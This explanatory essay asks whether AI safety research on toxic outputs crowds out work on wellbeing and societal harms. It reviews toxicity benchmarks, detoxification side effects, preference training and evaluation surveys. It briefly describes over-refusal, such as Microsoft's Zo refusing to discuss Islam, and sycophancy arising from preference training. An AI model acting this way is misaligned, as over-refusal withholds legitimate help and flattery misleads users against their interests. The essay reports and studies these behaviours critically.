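# Does AI safety research on offensive outputs crowd out work on harms to wellbeing and society?

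## The kinds of harm and what crowding out would mean

AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of the research on chatbots has tested single replies. Researchers send a model prompts and count how often its replies contain slurs, threats or explicit text. Critics say this leaves too little attention for harms that build up with use, such as dependence on a chatbot for company, lost skills, or effects on work and politics. Some researchers reply that AI safety already includes such harms. Others think the real competition for money and attention comes from research on catastrophic risk, the chance of very large-scale harm from misuse of advanced AI or loss of human control over it.

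### One reply, one user, many users

A content-level harm is one that a reader can see in a single output. For example, if a user asks for a joke about the neighbours and the reply contains an ethnic slur, a reader can tell that the reply is bad without knowing who the user was or what happened next.

Software can look for this harm because it is in the text itself. A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely people are to see a text as rude, hateful or abusive. One widely used classifier is Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The program also separately scores insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and sexually explicit language. Publishers and moderators use it to police comment sections, and AI researchers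 adopted it for their own work. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

Wellbeing harm is damage to a user's mental health, relationships or abilities, and it often builds up over many conversations. It includes emotional reliance, which is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other relationships or ways of coping, and deskilling, which is the loss of an ability because a person hands the task to a machine. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, imagine a student who keeps a chatbot as a companion for months. Each answer would pass the usual checks, but the student might still come to depend on the chatbot for comfort and for decisions. A tester with the whole transcript and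 a perfect toxicity classifier would miss this harm, because detecting a change in the student requires measuring the student. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that finding manipulative wording in a reply does not establish that it changed anyone's decision.

Societal harm is damage to groups, institutions or the economy that arises from use by many people. Suppose recruiters at thousands of firms ask the same few models to rank applicants, and the models rank one group slightly lower than they should. No single ranking looks wrong and no applicant could detect the bias, but over millions of applications the group loses many jobs. Small shifts in opinion could add up in the same way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If those systems moved one user in a thousand toward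 a political party, they would move at least 700,000 people. Experiments on individual users can miss such effects, as Ibrahim and colleagues concede about the studies they recommend.

These categories overlap. A reply that encourages self-harm is a bad output, and it also harms the wellbeing of a person who reads it in a crisis. Researchers commonly classify it as a content problem. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, define "content safety" to include self-harm along with hate, harassment, extremism, sexual material and misinformation. Work on offensive outputs has therefore included some work on wellbeing, and any count of the two will depend on which category includes self-harm.

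Even here, testing single replies catches only part of the problem. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites research on conversations in which risk rises too gradually for keyword filters or checks on each response to detect. It also cites evidence that abrupt refusals can distress users. Making a chatbot refuse whenever someone mentions suicide could therefore improve its content scores while leaving a frightened person worse off.

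Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, can result from the way developers train these systems. In preference training, a developer collects several answers to the same prompt, has people or another AI judge which is better, and adjusts the model toward the kind of answer that wins. Developers can use this method to make offensive replies rarer, but people also like to hear that they are right, so the same judgements can also reward sycophancy. A reply that warmly endorses a terrible plan contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to flag. Outsiders can check whether a developer tested for sycophancy by reading the system card, the document in which the company reports the tests it ran before or at release. The card is useful evidence of what a company paid attention to, though the company chooses what to report.

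### Lazar and Nelson's complaint, and a third claim on the same people

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued in the journal *Science* that AI safety was too narrow. Seth Lazar works at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson considered the field's prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes their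 statement that making AI safe includes limiting the risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

In Lazar and Nelson's account, trust-and-safety staff were losing their jobs while a technical research programme for advanced AI gained. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describes trust-and-safety work as a mixture of policy design, threat analysis and content moderation, mainly to protect users from malicious actors. These teams include the people who take down slurs and threats, though more often in users' posts than in a model's replies. Since some of the staff losing their jobs handled offensive text, Lazar and Nelson were hardly complaining that work on such text had displaced everything else. Their article supports the view that AI safety was too narrow in 2023, but it doesn't directly support the idea that tests for slurs had made it so.

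The question leaves out work on catastrophic risk. People who do this work come from many of the same university departments as people who test chatbots for abuse or study their users, and they apply to some of the same companies, foundations and government institutes. Much of the criticism from 2023 was aimed at them. An article in The Conversation, written as Britain prepared its first AI safety summit, criticised "alignment" (research on making AI systems behave as people want) for dwelling on hypothetical future systems and missing bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a similar complaint from AI ethics researchers, who believed that work on existential risk (roughly, catastrophic risk at the scale of human extinction) was drawing money and talent away and was better at recruiting students. It also reports that some alignment researchers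 denied any such imbalance.

With three parties in play, a shortage of work on wellbeing does not point to a culprit. Testing for offensive text might have taken the resources, or research on catastrophic risk might have, or nobody might have taken anything. Nor do the parties line up neatly. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and under the last they include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which belong to societal and wellbeing harm. Their 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. That cost bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects the place they had held the year before, while jobs and autonomy stayed in. The stated reason was to complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel. Someone who tracked this one publication would record a loss of attention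 to bias, when the editors intended a division of labour. (People also disagree about which of these harms deserve the name "AI safety" at all.)

### Neglect and crowding out

A harm is neglected when it receives little work relative to its importance, whatever the cause. Crowding out happens when work on one harm reduces the work that people would otherwise have done on another. Critics of AI safety often confuse the two, but showing each requires different evidence. Medical research has examples of both.

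In *Global distribution of research efforts*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) measured neglect by comparing each disease's share of research articles with its share of the global burden of disease. They counted the burden in years of life lost to illness, disability or early death, and they used 8.6 million articles from 1999 to 2021. Cancers received more research than their burden would suggest, and heart disease received less. They summarized the overall mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of r × log(r/b) over all diseases, where r is a disease's share of research and b is its share of the burden. The divergence is zero when the shares match and grows as they differ more.

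The divergence between research and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, mostly because the disease burden changed rather than the research. When Schmallenbach and colleagues held research shares at their 1999 values and let only the disease burden change, they found almost the same decline. A measure of neglect can therefore change a great deal without any field taking resources from another. Chatbot research also has no agreed unit for comparing a thousand slurs with one teenager's year of growing isolation, so a claim of neglect there rests on a judgement about importance that the other side may not share.

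Harms to wellbeing and society could plausibly be neglected for reasons unrelated to competition with work on offensive outputs. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) links the neglect to method, because technical researchers tend to treat people as a source of training signal and seldom study them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that about 1% of safety papers study people. Ibrahim and colleagues add practical obstacles: companies hold the most useful chat logs, controlled studies with volunteers are expensive, and researchers cannot ethically make someone dependent on a chatbot to study the effects. These obstacles would remain even if every laboratory stopped testing for toxicity.

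A claim of crowding out requires showing that both kinds of work draw on a shared resource, such as a budget, staff time or journal space, and that one kind has grown. It also requires reason to think that the resource would otherwise have gone to the other kind. This is the hardest part to show because it concerns something that did not happen.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to estimate crowding out. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics* (Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues, 2021) projected the earlier publishing trend of nine leading medical journals through the rest of 2020. On that trend, the journals would have published 1,632 studies on subjects other than COVID between February and December. They published 1,344, which is 18% fewer. The *Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and three others cut their unrelated studies from a median of 19 a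 week to 15. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and two others added COVID papers while keeping their unrelated studies roughly level, so the space in some journals evidently wasn't fixed.

Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, went further and followed the grants as well as the papers. They took 3.6 million articles, scored each subject heading by how often it appeared alongside COVID in 2020, and compared output before and after January of that year. Their basic model is

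Y = β₀ + β₁P + β₂G + β₃PG + ε

where Y is output, P marks the months after the outbreak and G marks fields related to COVID. The coefficient β₁ is then the change in unrelated fields, and β₃ is the extra change in related ones. Publications in unrelated fields fell by 10 to 12%, clinical trial publications fell by 24%, and grants moved away from subjects far from COVID. This is close to what proof of displacement looks like, but it has a weak spot. β₁ picks up everything that 2020 did to unrelated research, closed hospitals and suspended trials included, and not just the pull of COVID funding.

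Percentages alone can mislead, because a field's share of funding can fall even when the amount it receives does not. In *'Show me the money'*, Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues (2024) traced American health aid to poorer countries from 1995 to 2019. The share for strengthening health systems fell from 42% in 1995 to 4% in 2007, as HIV funding grew. In dollars, however, health-systems funding showed no significant trend over the whole period, with a median of about $615 million a year. Total aid grew from $1.5 billion to $8.3 billion between 2000 and 2007, and most of the increase went to HIV. One can still argue that some of the new money should have gone to clinics and staff, but to call this crowding out, one would have to show that donors would have given the money even without HIV.

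In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) similarly test the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. They ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on current problems. Investment in generative AI did soar, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and richer companies could pay for both kinds of work. They find the claim largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A bigger reservation is that their evidence comes mostly from laws, company statements and public interest. Public attention can grow for two causes at once, but a small safety team with a release deadline has much less room to take on more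 work.

By this standard, the *Science* article leaves the causal question open. Lazar and Nelson contrast rising investment with shrinking trust-and-safety teams, but a company cutting costs in general could have done both without moving money from one to the other. A budget showing such a transfer would settle the question for that company. The narrower charge against tests of offensive text would gain strong support if a team dropped a study of users to run more toxicity tests, or if wellbeing research fell below its earlier trend as such testing spread. Growth in both would count against the charge, though not conclusively, since wellbeing research might have grown faster without the competition. The two kinds of work can also help each other. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once an experiment with people has tied a pattern of wording to a harm, testers can search for that pattern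 in single replies, using much the same cheap methods they use to look for slurs.

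## Toxic text as a measurable safety problem, from 2020 to now

Offensive text was the first harm that kept language models away from ordinary customers. In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because it posted abuse. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a coordinated group of users had exploited a weakness in the chatbot to make it do so.

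Unlike Tay, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to selected developers in 2020, could produce offensive text without being attacked. It continues whatever text it receives, using patterns learned from an enormous number of web pages. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave it the neutral opening of a joke about two Muslims walking into an unnamed place. Of 100 continuations, 66 were violent, compared with about 15% when the joke was about Christians. In a separate analogy test, the model matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Putting a compliment to Muslims before the joke helped, but even the six most effective adjectives only reduced the violent share to 20%. The measure was crude, since it counted any continuation containing a word such as "shooting" as violent, regardless of who committed the violence. Still, the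 gap between 66% and 15% is too wide for the word list to explain.

A developer building on such a model could not predict which customers would see toxic text. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on one of its own large models, warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be "very problematic for applications". At that rate, a writing assistant that makes a million suggestions a day would produce 10,000 toxic ones. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to reduce toxicity and needed a way to measure it.

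### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) provided the measure that most later work adopted. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one for toxicity with the Perspective API classifier. Because abusive sentences are rare on the open web, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. They cut all 100,000 sentences in half and used the first halves as prompts. The classifier rated about 22,000 of these prompts as toxic and about 77,000 as non-toxic.

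A tester gives each prompt to the model 25 times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the continuations differ. Each runs to at most 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Perspective API then gives every continuation a score between 0 and 1. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j for prompt i, and there are N prompts, the two headline measures are

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

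toxicity probability = (1/N) × (number of prompts for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5)

The first measure is the highest of each prompt's 25 toxicity scores, averaged over all prompts. The second is the share of prompts that produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

The second measure rises quickly with the number of continuations. If a model has a 2% chance of producing something toxic on each try, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. GPT-3's toxicity probability was 50% on non-toxic prompts and 87% on toxic ones. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the 50% figure would correspond to only 2.7% of continuations being toxic, not half. The true average must have been somewhat higher, because some prompts were riskier than others and a prompt with ten toxic continuations still counts only once.

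Expected maximum toxicity is also easy to misread. Perspective's scores measure the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe it is, so a text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.6, and a death threat and a playground insult can get the same score. Jigsaw had also trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia and news sites rather than on text from language models. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 continuations by GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, their judgments matched the classifier's 80% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary web documents.

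They also tried to repair GPT-2. A list of banned words barely helped, taking the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text cut it to 23%. A slower method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, reached 17%. (That last figure may flatter the method, because they drew only 10 continuations per prompt with it, and fewer tries mean fewer chances to fail.)

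### Detoxification and its side effects

Within a year, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) had reduced the score almost to zero. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, they removed toxic documents from the training text, steered the model as it generated text, and had it produce several continuations and keep one that a second classifier rated clean. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

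| Model | Reported by | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Gehman and colleagues | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Gehman and colleagues | 50% | 87% |
| GPT-2 after further training on non-toxic text | Gehman and colleagues | 23% | 59% |
| DeepMind's model, untreated | Welbl and colleagues | 44% | 87% |
| DeepMind's model, all three methods | Welbl and colleagues | 1% | 8% |

Human raters confirmed that the treated models were less toxic on average. But when Welbl and colleagues showed raters the continuations that the toxicity classifier still scored above 0.75 after strong treatment, the raters found most of them harmless, so pushing the score lower at that point mostly meant removing harmless text. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", which the classifier had learned to associate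 with abuse because abusive commenters use it so often.

The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Prediction worsened more for text about actresses than for text about actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English more typical of white Americans.

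Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 with other methods. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Steering the model with a classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. With another method at full strength, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times the figure for white-aligned English to almost 400 times. That setting is too extreme for a commercial product, but the gap widened steadily as the method's strength increased. Xu and colleagues traced the gap to the labelled comments used to train the classifiers. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect had marked harmless sentences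 as toxic, and much real abuse names the group it targets.

So a method meant to protect minorities from insult made the model worse at serving them. Xu and colleagues also describe this fault in Zo, Microsoft's replacement for its chatbot Tay. Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Zo's silence is an early case of over-refusal, in which a system turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. RealToxicityPrompts cannot detect over-refusal, since an apology scores close to zero for toxicity and a model that refused everything would get a nearly perfect score. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad examination of OpenAI's models, found low toxicity in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 along with some refusals of toxic prompts, and took both as signs of responsible development. That is a fair reading when the prompt is abusive, but measuring over-refusal requires a separate test with harmless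 prompts. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests as permitted ones that were as similar as possible, then used the rewritten requests to train GPT-4 not to refuse too much.

### Did alignment solve the problem and create the market?

Preference training could change a model's behaviour without discarding most of its training text. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's attempts, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings.

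The effect on toxicity was smaller than the method's later reputation suggests. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared in both classifier scores and human ratings. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It also did no better on two standard tests of bias. The training had clearly made the model better at following instructions, so it reduced toxicity only when the prompt asked for respectful text.

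In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar nevertheless credit preference training for the whole consumer market. (Lazar is the philosopher who had complained in *Science* that AI safety was too narrow.) They argue that GPT-3 could already write homework essays, one of the things people later used ChatGPT for, but that offering such a product to the general public was unthinkable before 2021 because the model repeated offensive stereotypes unprovoked. Their example is the joke about two Muslims. In their account, preference training "very substantially solved this problem", and a multi-billion-dollar industry followed. For contrast they point to Galactica, which Meta launched a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. They limit their claim to accidental harms, and accept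 that a determined user can still extract abuse and that an aligned chatbot can be harmful in other ways or rest on a creepy idea.

Accidental toxicity fell a long way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives a rate of 0.73% on RealToxicityPrompts. That is a share of outputs, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 50%, which is a share of prompts. By the earlier arithmetic, at most 1 − 0.9927²⁵ of prompts, about 17%, would draw a toxic continuation from GPT-4 in 25 tries at the same threshold. These prompts are also far nastier than those in normal use. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) put thousands of academic questions to ChatGPT and found average scores of 0.031 in the humanities and 0.018 in science and engineering. The highest single score in either group was 0.373, well below the 0.5 threshold, so someone asking for help with an essay was unlikely to get a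 toxic answer.

Stereotypes proved harder to remove. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the Muslim joke test with a stricter definition of violence, checking by hand whether each continuation attributed a crime to the people named. InstructGPT produced few violent continuations when the prompt named a religion. When the prompt instead used personal names common among followers of a religion, the share of violent continuations was several times higher, and it was highest for Muslim names. ChatGPT, released later, showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT when the prompt named the religion, though a weaker one than Abid and colleagues had found in GPT-3. These results count against Narayanan and colleagues on the example they chose, but less against their main point, because few customers use a chatbot to complete a sentence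 someone else wrote.

It is also unclear how much of the fall came from preference training. OpenAI combined several steps in GPT-4, and developers had been cleaning their training text as well. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports, from an interview with Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman, that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to check outputs and remove harmful training data. InstructGPT's modest result makes the combination a likelier cause than any single technique.

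The claim about the market is the weakest part of the argument, because the training that made models more polite also made them much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and even preferred those of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Customers may have come to ChatGPT because it answered their questions. Galactica doesn't help decide whether politeness or usefulness mattered more, because its output was both biased and nonsensical. Microsoft wrote in 2016 that some 40 million people in China were using its chatbot XiaoIce, so a mass market for chatbots existed before preference training, though not necessarily one for models like GPT-3. The safest conclusion is that large companies would not have released an abusive model to the public, so reducing toxicity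 was probably necessary for ChatGPT's success but not the main cause of it.

Even this weaker version complicates the charge of crowding out. People come to rely emotionally on a chatbot only if they enjoy talking to it for months, and they would have stopped using one that insulted them at random. Work on offensive text may have contributed to wellbeing harm by making chatbots pleasant enough to use, whether or not it reduced the budget for studying that harm.

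### Content testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still produce many tests of model outputs. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018, only seven of which had become popular. Two benchmarks may both report a "safety score" but use different judges and different rules for combining results. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) nonetheless describes the number of safety benchmarks as low compared with the number that test skills such as mathematics. Its list runs from RealToxicityPrompts through tests of implied hate speech to SALAD-Bench, a 2024 collection that covers many kinds of harm.

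Benchmarks now cover a wider range of subjects, but their methods have changed less. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 check for harms their designers had specified in advance, usually with fixed prompts. Only two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. The main result was a pass or fail rate in 166 of the 210, and just 36 distinguished serious failures from slight ones. Refusal rates are a common score, so benchmarks that contain only harmful requests still can't detect over-refusal.

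Yu and colleagues also show how little a pass rate reveals about exposure. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests on one benchmark and 84.8% of sexual ones. Hateful or toxic requests made up 0.14% of a large collection of real conversations, and sexual ones made up 5.9%. Multiplying each share by the rate at which the model failed to refuse gives about 7 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 and about 900 sexual ones. (Yu and colleagues report the equivalent of 120 for sexual requests, which does not follow from their inputs.) Although the two refusal rates look similar, unrefused sexual requests would be more than a hundred times as common as hateful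 ones, assuming that the benchmark's requests resemble real ones. By this estimate, hateful text, the original concern of this line of research, is now rare in ordinary use.

That holds mainly for English. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. They cite a test in which a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of Swahili prompts meant to get round its safeguards. By 2026 developers had largely blocked attempts made in a single message, but attempts spread over a conversation still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time in languages with little training data. They infer that companies had fixed "the vulnerability that was easy to benchmark".

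Other researchers worry that successful methods for preventing harmful outputs can also contribute to societal harm. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that a technique for making a model withhold bomb instructions can also be used to make it withhold history. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

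Whether content work still absorbs much research depends on the kind of work. Scoring a new model's ordinary output for toxicity became routine early. When Meta released a large model called OPT in 2022, its researchers followed the procedure from a recent Google model, generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and charting the results. *OPT* (2022) reports in two paragraphs that the model was more toxic than its rivals. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective API, the classifier used for this scoring, and cites "less demand for a standalone tool". Research has moved on to neglected languages, attacks over several turns, and the faults of the benchmarks themselves. The 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue show that this work is active, but they are a poor measure of the effort it takes, because two students can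 build a benchmark in a summer.

### Why a cheap score attracts papers

RealToxicityPrompts was quick and inexpensive to run, which helps explain why it attracted so much work. A full run needs 2.5 million continuations. GPT-2 took about 0.2 seconds for each, so one machine could finish in six days and a small cluster overnight, and Perspective API was free. Welbl and colleagues could get human ratings for only 300 continuations per model, each rated by at least three people, with training and welfare checks for raters who would be reading abuse. They describe automatic scoring as a "low-cost" first indication, but many later researchers treated it as the final result.

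A score that is easy to compute also makes a paper easier to finish and publish. A doctoral student can change the training method on Monday and know by the weekend whether the number went down. Reviewers can compare it with last year's number and accept a large improvement as progress without further argument. The 17-fold improvement that Welbl and colleagues achieved on non-toxic prompts might need more argument because, as they acknowledged, most of the remaining high scores were by then false alarms. The incentive to publish doesn't weaken when the score stops tracking the harm. Yu and colleagues see the same habit across the field in 2026, with prompts "optimized for ease of measurement".

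Researchers have no comparable score for dependence, and no agreed threshold, like the 0.5 used for toxicity scores, at which companionship becomes reliance. A researcher who suspects that a companion chatbot is displacing its users' friendships has to recruit several hundred people, find a comparison group, follow both for months and keep most of them from dropping out. By the time the results are in, the developer has probably replaced the model, and a critic can say that the new one behaves differently. A student with three years of funding could attempt one such study or publish several papers on toxicity.

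This mechanism explains neglect better than it explains crowding out. The people who lowered toxicity scores were mostly computer scientists who had computing power and were used to working on text. Without Perspective, many of them would probably have picked another automatic score, perhaps for factual errors, and few would have started interviewing lonely teenagers. The toxicity test also costs so little to run that abolishing it would free hardly any money for studies of users. Crowding out is more plausible in a company's small safety team, because a team judged by its scores has a reason to choose problems that can be scored.

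If research on wellbeing harms is limited mainly by the difficulty of measuring them, it should follow quickly once someone finds a way to score part of a harm automatically. Self-harm already fits this pattern, since standard content tests cover the part that is visible in a single reply. Sycophancy is the next candidate, because a tester can ask a model the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion and count how often the answer changes. Emotional reliance would be much harder to score this way because it shows more in the user than in the transcript.

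## Google DeepMind's list of harms and what developers test

Researchers who worked on toxic text in 2021 already knew about harms that are harder to score. In the year that Welbl and colleagues nearly eliminated toxic continuations at DeepMind, the same laboratory published a long list of other things that could go wrong with language models. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas. Toxic language was one of the 21. (Mia Glaese was an author of both papers.)

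### The 21 risks

| Area | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | A model defines a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | 3 | A model reveals private data from its training text |
| Misinformation | 3 | A model tells someone with the symptoms of an aneurysm that they are probably hungover |
| Malicious uses | 4 | A model writes an email for a scammer who is posing as a relative |
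| Human-computer interaction | 3 | A chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Automation makes some jobs worse and undercuts creative work |

The last two areas contain seven of the 21 risks and roughly match wellbeing harm and societal harm. In the therapist example, the user feels anxious and sad and asks for therapy or a friend. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people may trust such a chatbot too much even when they know it is a machine, because they respond socially to anything that talks like a person. They gave this warning a year before ChatGPT came out, so ignorance of these risks can't explain why so few tests for them followed.

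But Weidinger and colleagues asked for different kinds of work on different harms. They labelled stereotypes and bad medical advice as "observed" risks, which needed mitigation and benchmarks. They labelled overreliance on humanlike chatbots as "anticipated", which meant first finding out how likely it was. The "anticipated" label was cautious, given that Microsoft's XiaoIce had tens of millions of users in 2016 and that they acknowledged some harms of this kind already occurred with older chatbots. A researcher looking for a benchmark to build would have seen that one was needed for stereotypes, but would have found no such request for overreliance.

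The list also left out risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away. For some of these risks, Weidinger and colleagues referred readers to the literature on existential risk and "AI Safety", which they still treated as a separate subject in 2021.

### Bad health advice in three layers

Two years later, a partly overlapping team at what was now Google DeepMind proposed a way to test for the whole range of harms, this time calling it safety evaluation, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). They cited Lazar and Nelson's complaint in *Science* and borrowed from safety engineering the idea that a system can fail even if each of its parts passes inspection, because people use it in ways that no test of the parts covers. They therefore divided evaluation into three layers.

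The capability layer covers the model and its components. It includes toxicity scores and checks of the training data and filters, as well as tests of the model's skills. The human interaction layer covers effects on people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. Researchers can work on all three layers at once.

To test a model at the capability layer on cases like the person with the headache, a tester writes a few thousand descriptions of symptoms, has doctors agree on the right advice for each, and counts how often the model misses an emergency. This is easy to repeat for every new model. But a frightened person might forget to mention the double vision, and the test won't show how the model handles that because the tester's descriptions are complete.

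At the human interaction layer, researchers would give volunteers a set of symptoms to imagine, let them consult the chatbot in their own words, and record what they decide to do. The result can reverse the ranking from the first layer. Suppose one chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations, but it sounds unsure and only 20% of those users follow it. Another gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, and 90% of those users follow it because it sounds like a doctor. The rate of harmful decisions is

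P(dangerous advice) × P(user follows it, given that it is dangerous)

which is 1% for the first chatbot and 1.8% for the second. The chatbot with the better score would do almost twice the damage.

A systemic study would measure whether people with serious symptoms now reach hospital later or earlier than they used to. They might arrive earlier if a chatbot persuades them to stop ignoring a headache. Testing at the other layers misses the effect of scale. A popular model may make the same mistake with everyone who describes a symptom, whereas a doctor who misjudges it endangers only that doctor's own patients. People may also rely on a system more when their friends and colleagues use it. But hospital records change for many reasons besides chatbots. Weidinger and colleagues accept that systemic effects are hard to measure, and suggest starting with forecasts and comparisons with similar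 technologies.

### What the surveys of tests found

The Google DeepMind team also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI it could find up to October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in their summary, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, that 85.6% of these evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer.

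Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to December 2023 and classified more than 200 evaluations published since 2018. Of these, 95 concerned toxicity or how models represent social groups. Few dealt with harm to human autonomy (which includes exploiting psychological vulnerabilities), malicious use, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. The few tests for autonomy and socioeconomic harm were more likely than the others to study users or society.

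Even the 95 overlap considerably, with almost a quarter measuring whether a model associates occupations with men or with women. Two well-known tests of this kind, Winogender and WinoBias, were originally designed to check whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later reused them as general measures of social bias, and their basic design influenced OpenAI's checks on the image generator DALL-E 2. Religion, age, disability and social class received much less attention.

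Rauh and colleagues also trace how developers reused a 2019 test of whether models write more negatively about some groups. OpenAI adapted it for GPT-3, DeepMind ran it with more prompts on its Gopher model, and Google used Gopher's prompts to test the toxicity of PaLM 2. They note that developers commonly borrow tests when they have little time before a release. This could keep testing narrow for years without any shift in funding, because later developers have no test to borrow for a harm that the first one left out.

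These counts are a poor guide to effort because a six-month study of users and a spreadsheet of prompts each count as one evaluation. The 9.1% may therefore understate the work that went into studying people. Rauh and colleagues also included a method only if someone had already applied it to generative AI, which excluded most older research on technology and loneliness. But the gap still mattered for developers choosing tests for a new model, because they need methods that are ready to use.

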